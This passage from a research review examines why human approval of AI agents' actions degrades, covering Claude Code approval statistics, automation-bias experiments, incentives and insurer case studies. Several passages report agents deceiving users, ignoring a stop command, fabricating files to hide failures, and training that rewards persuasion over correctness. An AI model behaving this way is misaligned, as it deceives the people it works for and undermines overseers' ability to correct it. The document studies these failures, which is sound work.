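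However, much of this success may be due to the agent. When Operator ran without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the sixteen traps outright and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. Supervised runs did worst on those five. In one of them, a site made an optional registration look compulsory, and only a quarter of supervised runs avoided the trap, compared with 40% of people working alone. Each figure is based on about a dozen people, so the exact percentages mean little, but as in the other experiments, the results were weak where the person had to decide. Participants also tended to focus on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the manipulation around it.

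Deliberate deception is even harder to catch. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), fewer than one in ten of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them.

### Plans and actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions in ordinary use. It had earlier reported 93%. Nearly all the requests may be safe, so neither figure is in itself a sign that oversight is failing.

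The planted-command experiment makes the approval rate worrying. Users who refused 3% of requests at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. Early in a session, the testers stopped 17% of the planted commands, well above that rate, so they were responding to the content of the commands. After 50 prompts they stopped 5%, which is close to what random refusal would achieve. The comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users are different people.

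The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for actions. Losing the habit of saying no therefore can't explain why they approve 97% of actions, since they often say no when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on.

Users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, though, such as preferring a different library or wanting a smaller change. People who ask for a plan at all may also be more careful than average or have harder tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Most intervention therefore keeps the work on course, which people can judge because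 they know what they wanted. Judging a shell command requires knowing what it will do to the machine.

The survey also compared how the same developers check code and how they check actions. Of all respondents, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among everyone else, which is not a reliable difference. Reviewing the code does not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Only 20% of developers kept logs or audited what their agents had done. These habits were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

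Approving the plan does not solve this problem either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and finds that they oversee agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Drawing on those interviews, Mitchell and colleagues point out that some developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. In the invoice example, the plan to send the auditor a summary would have been sound, but a later step departed from it and caused the harm. The final prompt did not show that step.

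### What changes with experience

Many users eventually stop seeing most of the prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some time either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

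A user who writes such a rule may think the commands are safe or may be tired of being asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval can reflect fatigue rather than preference. Either way, the rule covers commands the user has not yet seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not convey what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

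Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of experienced users. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

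That is plausible, and part of the change is surely sensible, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

How often experienced users interrupt an agent is weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, the largest group, and found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder work, which would need more human input anyway. It also says that software is unusually easy to test, so the same habits may not suit other fields.

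Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. A person can halt a long rewrite halfway and restore the old version, but may not be able to recover a deleted database or recall a sent email. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Awareness of the risks does not seem to make people check more closely either. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported checking less closely than others for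 six of the seven types of action. Heavier reliance on agents, which the adjustment may not fully capture, could make developers both more likely to know of problems and less likely to check closely. Hearing about problems is unlikely to make people careless.

Some experienced users check their agents more closely when the risk is higher. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, does the same before his agent sends reviews of colleagues' code. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples show that selective checking is possible but not how common it is.

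### Harm in real sessions

The planted commands could do no damage, so Anthropic also looked for harm in real work. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Harm this serious that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

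These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the one-in-sixteen figure for manual mode is not the rate of serious harm across all manual sessions. The two modes are also hard to compare because users chose the mode themselves. If many of them, like the engineer at Gusto, save manual approval for live infrastructure, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more is at stake. The flagging could also distort the result, because a system that flags sessions in which the classifier blocked something would add many harmless sessions to the auto mode total and lower its percentage.

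Even a fair comparison would not isolate the quality of human judgement, because users with broad approval rules may never have seen the commands that did the damage in their manual sessions. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules and sends the commands to the classifier. The 6.3% therefore describes manual approval as people have configured it, with many prompts already turned off. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

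## Why does checking turn into agreement?

Most overseers drift into agreement without deciding to stop checking. Psychologists were studying how this happens in simulated cockpits decades before programmers had AI agents to approve.

### Errors that come with the aid

In a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

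*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, separates two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not announce it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid even though other information contradicts it. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on their screen.

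| Events | Average handled correctly, with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students scored higher overall with the aid than without it, even though the last column favors the group without the aid, who received no instructions and so could not follow the six wrong ones. But the students with the aid scored 88.7, and someone who copied it perfectly would have scored 88. They got nearly six of the aid's twelve wrong events right, and got about five of its 88 right events wrong. As in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the person added less than one percentage point to the machine's score.

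The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Professional pilots showed the same gap between belief and behaviour. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false engine-fire warning. The pilots had just heard that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, but afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have justified doing so.

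Skitka suggested that people choose whatever takes the least effort, treat the computer as an authority, and share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague. Her data fit the last idea, since students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The same research tested some obvious remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and printing "Verify" beside each instruction did not reduce either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. AI products that remind users to double-check the output are using a remedy close to the printed word "Verify".

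### Seeing the answer first

An approval prompt shows overseers the system's answer before they have formed their own. A first answer pulls later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily when they see it before making up their minds.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested how far experts resist this pull. It recruited 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. They used Claude Code to help evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The analysts had to make several choices on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. For each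 choice, a coin flip decided which option Claude Code would favour, and it then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

Analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it if the agent leaned the other way. The agent's lean had no clear effect of its own on the final question of whether to continue the programme. But the coin flips behind the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An overseer who reserved judgement for the last step would therefore have found the matter mostly settled.

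More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The analysts did not make the kind of error seen in the cockpit experiments, since both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The agent also argued for its suggestions, so the trial measures anchoring and persuasion together. But the analysts' sign-off added almost no independent judgement to the analysis, and their own accounts would not have revealed that.

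*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of having an answer on the screen. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With advice available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers from 27% to 9%, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026). People's confidence nearly doubled. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or the experimenters had displayed it unprompted.

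Because the advice was always wrong, the fall in accuracy doesn't show how people do with AI in ordinary use. The fall in "I don't know" answers matters more here, because a system that waits for approval gives an unsure overseer time to find out more, and people who no longer feel unsure will not use that time.

### Rare errors

Most of what a competent agent proposes is harmless, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in the images people searched. People missed 7% of targets when one appeared half the time and 30% when one appeared 1% of the time. Researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage images, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with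 probe trials* reports that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as volunteers.

People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

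A little probability shows why this need not be carelessness. Let *r* be the share of requests that are harmful. An overseer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting every mistake equally, should refuse only when the evidence is at least

(1 − *r*) / *r*

times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. When half the requests are harmful, this threshold is 1, so any evidence pointing towards harm is enough. At 1 in 100 it is 99, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 999. People who search for rare targets seem to adjust in this direction, which keeps their total number of mistakes low while they miss more and more of the targets.

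Counting every mistake equally is wrong, however, when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold drops by a factor of 200, to about 0.5 when 1 in 100 requests is harmful and 5 when 1 in 1,000 is. Overseers learn how rare harm is from every request they see, but they learn how bad it is only from the few that go wrong. Rewards can partly correct for this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that dividing rewards unequally between targets helped people detect the rare ones, but rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

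Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of removing the effect. Making people respond more slowly did not work, and neither did having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only method that helped was adding occasional bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This method also produced more false alarms. Some misses are hasty responses, which people catch if they can correct their last answer. An "undo" button would help with those if the action can be undone.

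Reading a command is different from searching an X-ray, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to coding agents. But the effect probably runs in the same direction, which is one more reason to expect people to catch a smaller share of bad requests in ordinary use than in the independent experiments on approving agents' actions, where bad requests were common.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation from the system should help overseers who lack the information to judge a request. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested this in the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition run by MIT Solve. *The Future of Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation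 with a written rationale.

Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry and about 19% more likely to agree with the model. Agreement rose further when the AI gave written rationales, especially on subjective criteria such as quality. How persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across criteria predicted whether screeners followed it. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* adds that some of the resulting rejections contradicted an expert panel's judgment, and the competition lost promising ideas as a result.

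Overall, though, both groups with AI help did better than the people working alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), a version of the team's paper, reports, based on screeners' mouse movements, that those who engaged more deeply with the model's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, especially when they had a written rationale. A rationale helps careful readers test the model's judgment, though it also gives less careful readers a reason to agree.

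SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another experiment, by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, in which people caught 16.2% of an AI system's errors when it explained itself in fluent prose and 37.5% when it gave only a number for how likely it was to be right. The first version of the paper called this a "persuasion paradox". The researchers removed the phrase in an August 2026 revision because the differences in error detection across the four kinds of support they tested just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They concluded instead that no single kind of support works everywhere.

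Whether people check the evidence may matter more than whether they get an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who relied more on an AI system used its explanations more, while those who checked the underlying evidence relied on it less. These are correlations, and the causation could run either way, since someone who already distrusts the system has more reason to check the evidence. In an approval prompt, the explanation might be a sentence stating that a deletion is safe, and the evidence would be a list of the files it would delete.

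Questioning the system does not always get an overseer closer to the evidence. In a field study of more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, summarised on the website State of AI, when experts fact-checked a language model or pointed out an inconsistency, the model defended its answer with more comparisons, flattery and dashboards instead of revising it. The summary is unsigned and newer models may behave differently, but an overseer who relies on the agent's reply is not getting an independent second opinion.

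### When people resist

Some experiments find little deference, or too much distrust. In one experiment, 139 people who knew about cybersecurity used an AI system to help them decide which internet domains to block. After the system explained its decisions, they trusted it less but performed no better, apparently because the explanations showed where the system's criteria differed from their own.

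Knowledge also mattered in two experiments on diagnosing skin disease. Explanations from a language model made 623 lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, but the physicians' confidence came to match their accuracy better, according to DHInsights. This gave them a better sense of when to be cautious, which an overseer needs when deciding whether to look further.

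Expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because the pilots and the causal-inference analysts were experts too. The analysts faced questions with no right answer, so they could not use their knowledge to refute the agent. The pilots could have checked five indicators but believed that an engine was on fire. People seem to resist a machine when they know enough to test its claim, a test can settle it, and they take the time to run one.

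Resisting an AI system can also make people doubt themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment with 440 people in which disagreement from an AI system lowered their confidence in their own judgement. The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. A person who refuses an agent's request may therefore feel less sure than one who approves it, even when the refusal was right.

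### When agreement pays

Someone who understands all of this may still be right, from a selfish point of view, not to check. Suppose that a check takes 50 cents' worth of the approver's time, that one action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $5,000, and that a check catches 80% of harmful actions. Each check then prevents an average loss of

0.001 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $4.

Each check costs the organisation 50 cents and saves it $4, so it wants every action checked. An approver who bears 5% of any loss, through a smaller bonus or a damaged reputation, saves 20 cents per check but spends 50, so the rational choice is to click "approve" without checking. Fifty cents is a realistic figure because, in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 39 seconds over a request with a full log, which costs about 50 cents at $46 an hour.

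The two sides would agree if the approver bore at least 12.5% of the loss. A programmer bears all of the loss when an agent is working on the programmer's own files, and so should check, but may bear very little when the agent can delete an employer's database.

A better agent can make this conflict worse. With a 5% share, the approver will check only if more than one action in 400 is harmful, but the organisation wants checks unless harm is rarer than one in 8,000. If an agent improves from one harmful action in 300 to one in 1,000, the approver stops checking, and the average loss from harmful actions that get approved rises from $3.33 to $5 per action.

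The 80% catch rate is generous. If people catch 27% of such rare events, as the game players did, a check is worth $1.35 to the organisation. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is worth 68 cents. At that value, the organisation has little reason to insist on checks either. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which would further lower the value of checking.

An employer could try paying for accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this becomes unaffordable. In a simple version of their model, the AI system is wrong with chance *p*, and a worker who makes an effort *e* between 0 and 1 catches that share of its errors, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. The worker earns *R* for each correct result. Effort adds *p* × *e* × *R* to expected pay, so the worker's best choice is *e* = *pR*, and the employer who wants effort *e*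 must offer

*R* = *e* / *p*.

To have 80% of errors caught, the employer must offer 80 per correct result (in the model's units of effort) when the system is wrong once in 100 times, and 800 when it is wrong once in 1,000. Nearly all of this money rewards results that were correct before the worker looked at them. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that bases payment only on observed accuracy, the payment must grow without limit as the system's errors become rarer. The employer can avoid this by planting errors and paying workers to catch them, because the worker's incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors.

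Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who first described the problem, conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting a better system, rely on the system alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert (*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton).

Financial incentives reduce deference but don't eliminate it. When Marcoccia and colleagues used money to reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones, people sought and followed the bad advice less. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without access to AI.

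### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Rebuilding lost skill takes longer than changing incentives, which an employer can do in a day. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and their awareness of what is going on. The system handles the routine work that kept them in practice, but they must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need practice most.

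People can lose awareness quickly. Skitka's students missed unannounced events within a session of little more than an hour, although their gauges were in plain view. Aviation Today cites a cockpit experiment as an example of the same problem. In it, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. Working through a list by hand makes a pilot look at the instruments.

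Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent generates plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can read them, so people rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and users take fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Each time they take a shortcut, people miss a chance to do the careful reasoning that oversight requires, and those who learn a field with an agent may never gain the knowledge to supervise it.

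The evidence for this argument is uneven. Several experiments show attention failing within a session, including the one in which people caught less after 50 prompts. Evidence of a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from people who use AI to do their work, which is not quite the same as supervising it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but those people may be just as capable the next day. When Anthropic introduced a randomised trial of AI help and coding skills in January 2026, it likewise distinguished the finding that people put less effort into assisted work from the question of whether this stops them developing skills.

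### Approval as a training signal

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that poor oversight could make AI systems harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how many tasks users accept as complete and how often users object. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any fluent reason. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour whatever tired people approve: confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less careful, and the cycle repeats. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever people approve actions that are wrong or poorly examined, because approval is easier to measure than correctness or careful review.

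The weakest assumption is often that people will notice when a system serves them badly and mark it down. An experiment published in September 2026 by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues shows how little they may notice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 233 people made decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Some consulted a neutral AI adviser, while others consulted one with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, in some cases using established influence tactics.

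The misaligned advisers made the odds of preferring a worse option five to eight times higher, yet 76% to 87% of people called them helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 87.2% found the neutral adviser helpful and 86.5% found one of the misaligned advisers helpful. A developer who trained on those ratings could barely tell the two apart. However, the researchers had instructed these advisers to mislead people, so the experiment does not show that training on approval produces misleading advisers.

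Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2024. They trained language models with standard human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were right. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task. This is the central step of the proposed loop, and nobody was trying to produce it. The models were much weaker than today's, and the judges were short of time, as people approving an agent's actions usually are.

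So experiments support three of the links: attention declines, convincing outputs win approval, and training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. It remains conjecture that enough approvals from tired users of agents reach training to matter, and that the resulting systems tire their users further. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

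They also point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. As they argue, this further weakens human correction, but it also means that approvals from tired humans may count for less in training than the loop requires.

The problem is more worrying when agents conceal their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not finish a task hid this by substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files. An agent that can predict what its overseer will not inspect could hide its failures there, and approval would then reward it for knowing the overseer's habits.

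### Will people adapt?

The obvious objection is that the effects are modest and temporary, because people will get used to agents as they got used to search engines and autocomplete. If so, designers who treat the effects as permanent will burden everyone with precautions long after they are needed.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and following a many-step plan as it runs is much harder than judging a page. Second, reports of fading attention are increasing. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them, and some improvements, such as better reasoning, can lead agents to make the mistakes that overseers must catch more often.

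The first reply is the strongest. The second relies largely on self-reports, which can't show whether the trouble will last. The third depends on the agent, since users need to adapt less to an agent that makes fewer mistakes, even if the remaining mistakes are harder to see.

People can learn to defer less. Skitka's students obeyed fewer wrong instructions after hearing about the two kinds of error, and the searchers in Wolfe's experiments found more rare targets after a burst of common ones. But Wolfe's searchers needed feedback on whether they had been right, which people who approve an agent's actions seldom get. Users of search engines discover a bad result as soon as they open it, while someone who lets an agent copy a password into a log file may hear about it months later or never. In the meantime, each uneventful approval makes checking seem a little less necessary.

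## What happens at work when staff can, or cannot, overrule the system?

Employees who notice that a system is wrong may still follow it, because they would lose time, a bonus or their job if they disagreed. Laboratory experiments on automation bias mostly leave out this pressure, since their participants have no manager who prefers the computer's answer. The evidence comes from workplaces, mostly ones with systems older and simpler than today's AI agents. In some of these workplaces, staff had little practical chance to disagree. In others, they often overruled the system, and researchers could check whether they were right to do so.

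### Where disagreement was hard or costly

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computed profile to determine what help each unemployed person could apply for. Staff interviewed the person, and a program scored each piece of data from 0 to 8 and turned the total into a profile, according to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights. The interview left little room for unusual circumstances. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, notes that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers. The program placed 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Being placed in profile III reduced a person's chances of getting help.

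Clerks could change the computed profile but seldom did. This is unlikely to reflect approval of the system, since in the government's own evaluation, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. The fixed answers may be part of the explanation, because they left clerks with few recorded facts to justify a different profile. Clerks also ran the interviews, so one who disagreed could have steered the answers without recording an override.

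Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the scheme to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. That objection did not concern the clerks' power to disagree with the tool. The government later scrapped the system.

American health insurance provides more evidence of pressure on staff. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages rehabilitation for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that NaviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need.

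NaviHealth gave its case managers targets based on those estimates. They had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, according to company documents that the health news site STAT obtained and Ars Technica described. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 16.6 days each, or 332 days in all. If the target applies to the total, a 3% margin allows about ten extra days and a 1% margin about three. One patient who needs another week would put the manager over the 1% limit unless other patients went home early.

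Staff could object, but nobody had to act on their objections. STAT (2023) reported that in 2021 employees complained that senior staff blocked their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. In several cases, the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections. Patients' families allege in their *Amended Complaint* (2024) that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the predictions. One former case manager told STAT that NaviHealth had fired her for missing the target, although she said it had cited late paperwork.

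UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage and relies on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each member's plan. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a NaviHealth spokesperson described the predictions as "estimates only", meant to help plan a patient's discharge. Even if both statements are true, the targets could still have determined the outcome of many cases, because a medical director may apply Medicare's criteria to a file prepared by a colleague with a length-of-stay target. In one case that Ross and Herman investigated for STAT, a NaviHealth medical director cited the predicted 16.6-day stay two days before the denial, when asserting that the patient no longer qualified.

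The lawsuit is best known for its claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. According to Potter, the plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nobody re-examining the other 99,800. The true error rate could be from 0.18%, if all the unexamined denials were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, so the low appeal rate doesn't show that errors are rare.

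Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage industry give a firmer minimum. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. At least 300,000 denials, or nearly one in ten of all denials, were therefore overturned on appeal.

The case against UnitedHealth has not reached trial. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more until he died. The judge held that federal law displaces several state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs'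 seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. The documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of a whole class of patients. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

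### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large American insurer, had doctors sign denials of claims they had not examined, according to former employees and internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system uses a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for each diagnosis. It marked claims that did not match the list for denial, and a company doctor signed off on them in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds.

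Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the same period. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

The savings depended on this speed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would then deny about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars when a nurse and then a doctor read the claim, as they usually do. A properly reviewed denial would therefore have cost more than it saved.

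It is unclear what would have happened to a doctor who refused to sign a batch. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to read files would have stood out. Debby Day, who reviewed other kinds of claims for Cigna, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired, according to a ProPublica report quoted in Angry Bear's *Click and close*. The share of marked claims that doctors declined to deny is also unknown, because the scorecards counted only denials.

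Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect" but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. In his view, the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, so reading each file would have been an "administrative hassle".

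Muney argues that a clear rule needs no medical judgement. If so, the doctor's signature adds only an appearance of review. The rule also led to mistakes that someone reading the file could have caught. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, but an outside doctor later reversed it.

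Two Cigna members sued in California, alleging that the company broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of claims, according to The Hospitalist. Potter lists the suit as still under way in September 2026, along with one against Humana, which used nH Predict.

### What an agreement rate can show

NaviHealth's target shows why agreement between predicted and actual stays proves little about a tool's accuracy. If staff had met the target, actual stays would have matched the predictions almost perfectly, whether or not the predictions suited the patients. A manager could then have cited the match as evidence that the tool was accurate.

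The same problem arises without targets. Let *w* be the share of a system's proposals that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of proposals the reviewer agrees with is

1 − *wc* − (1 − *w*)*f*.

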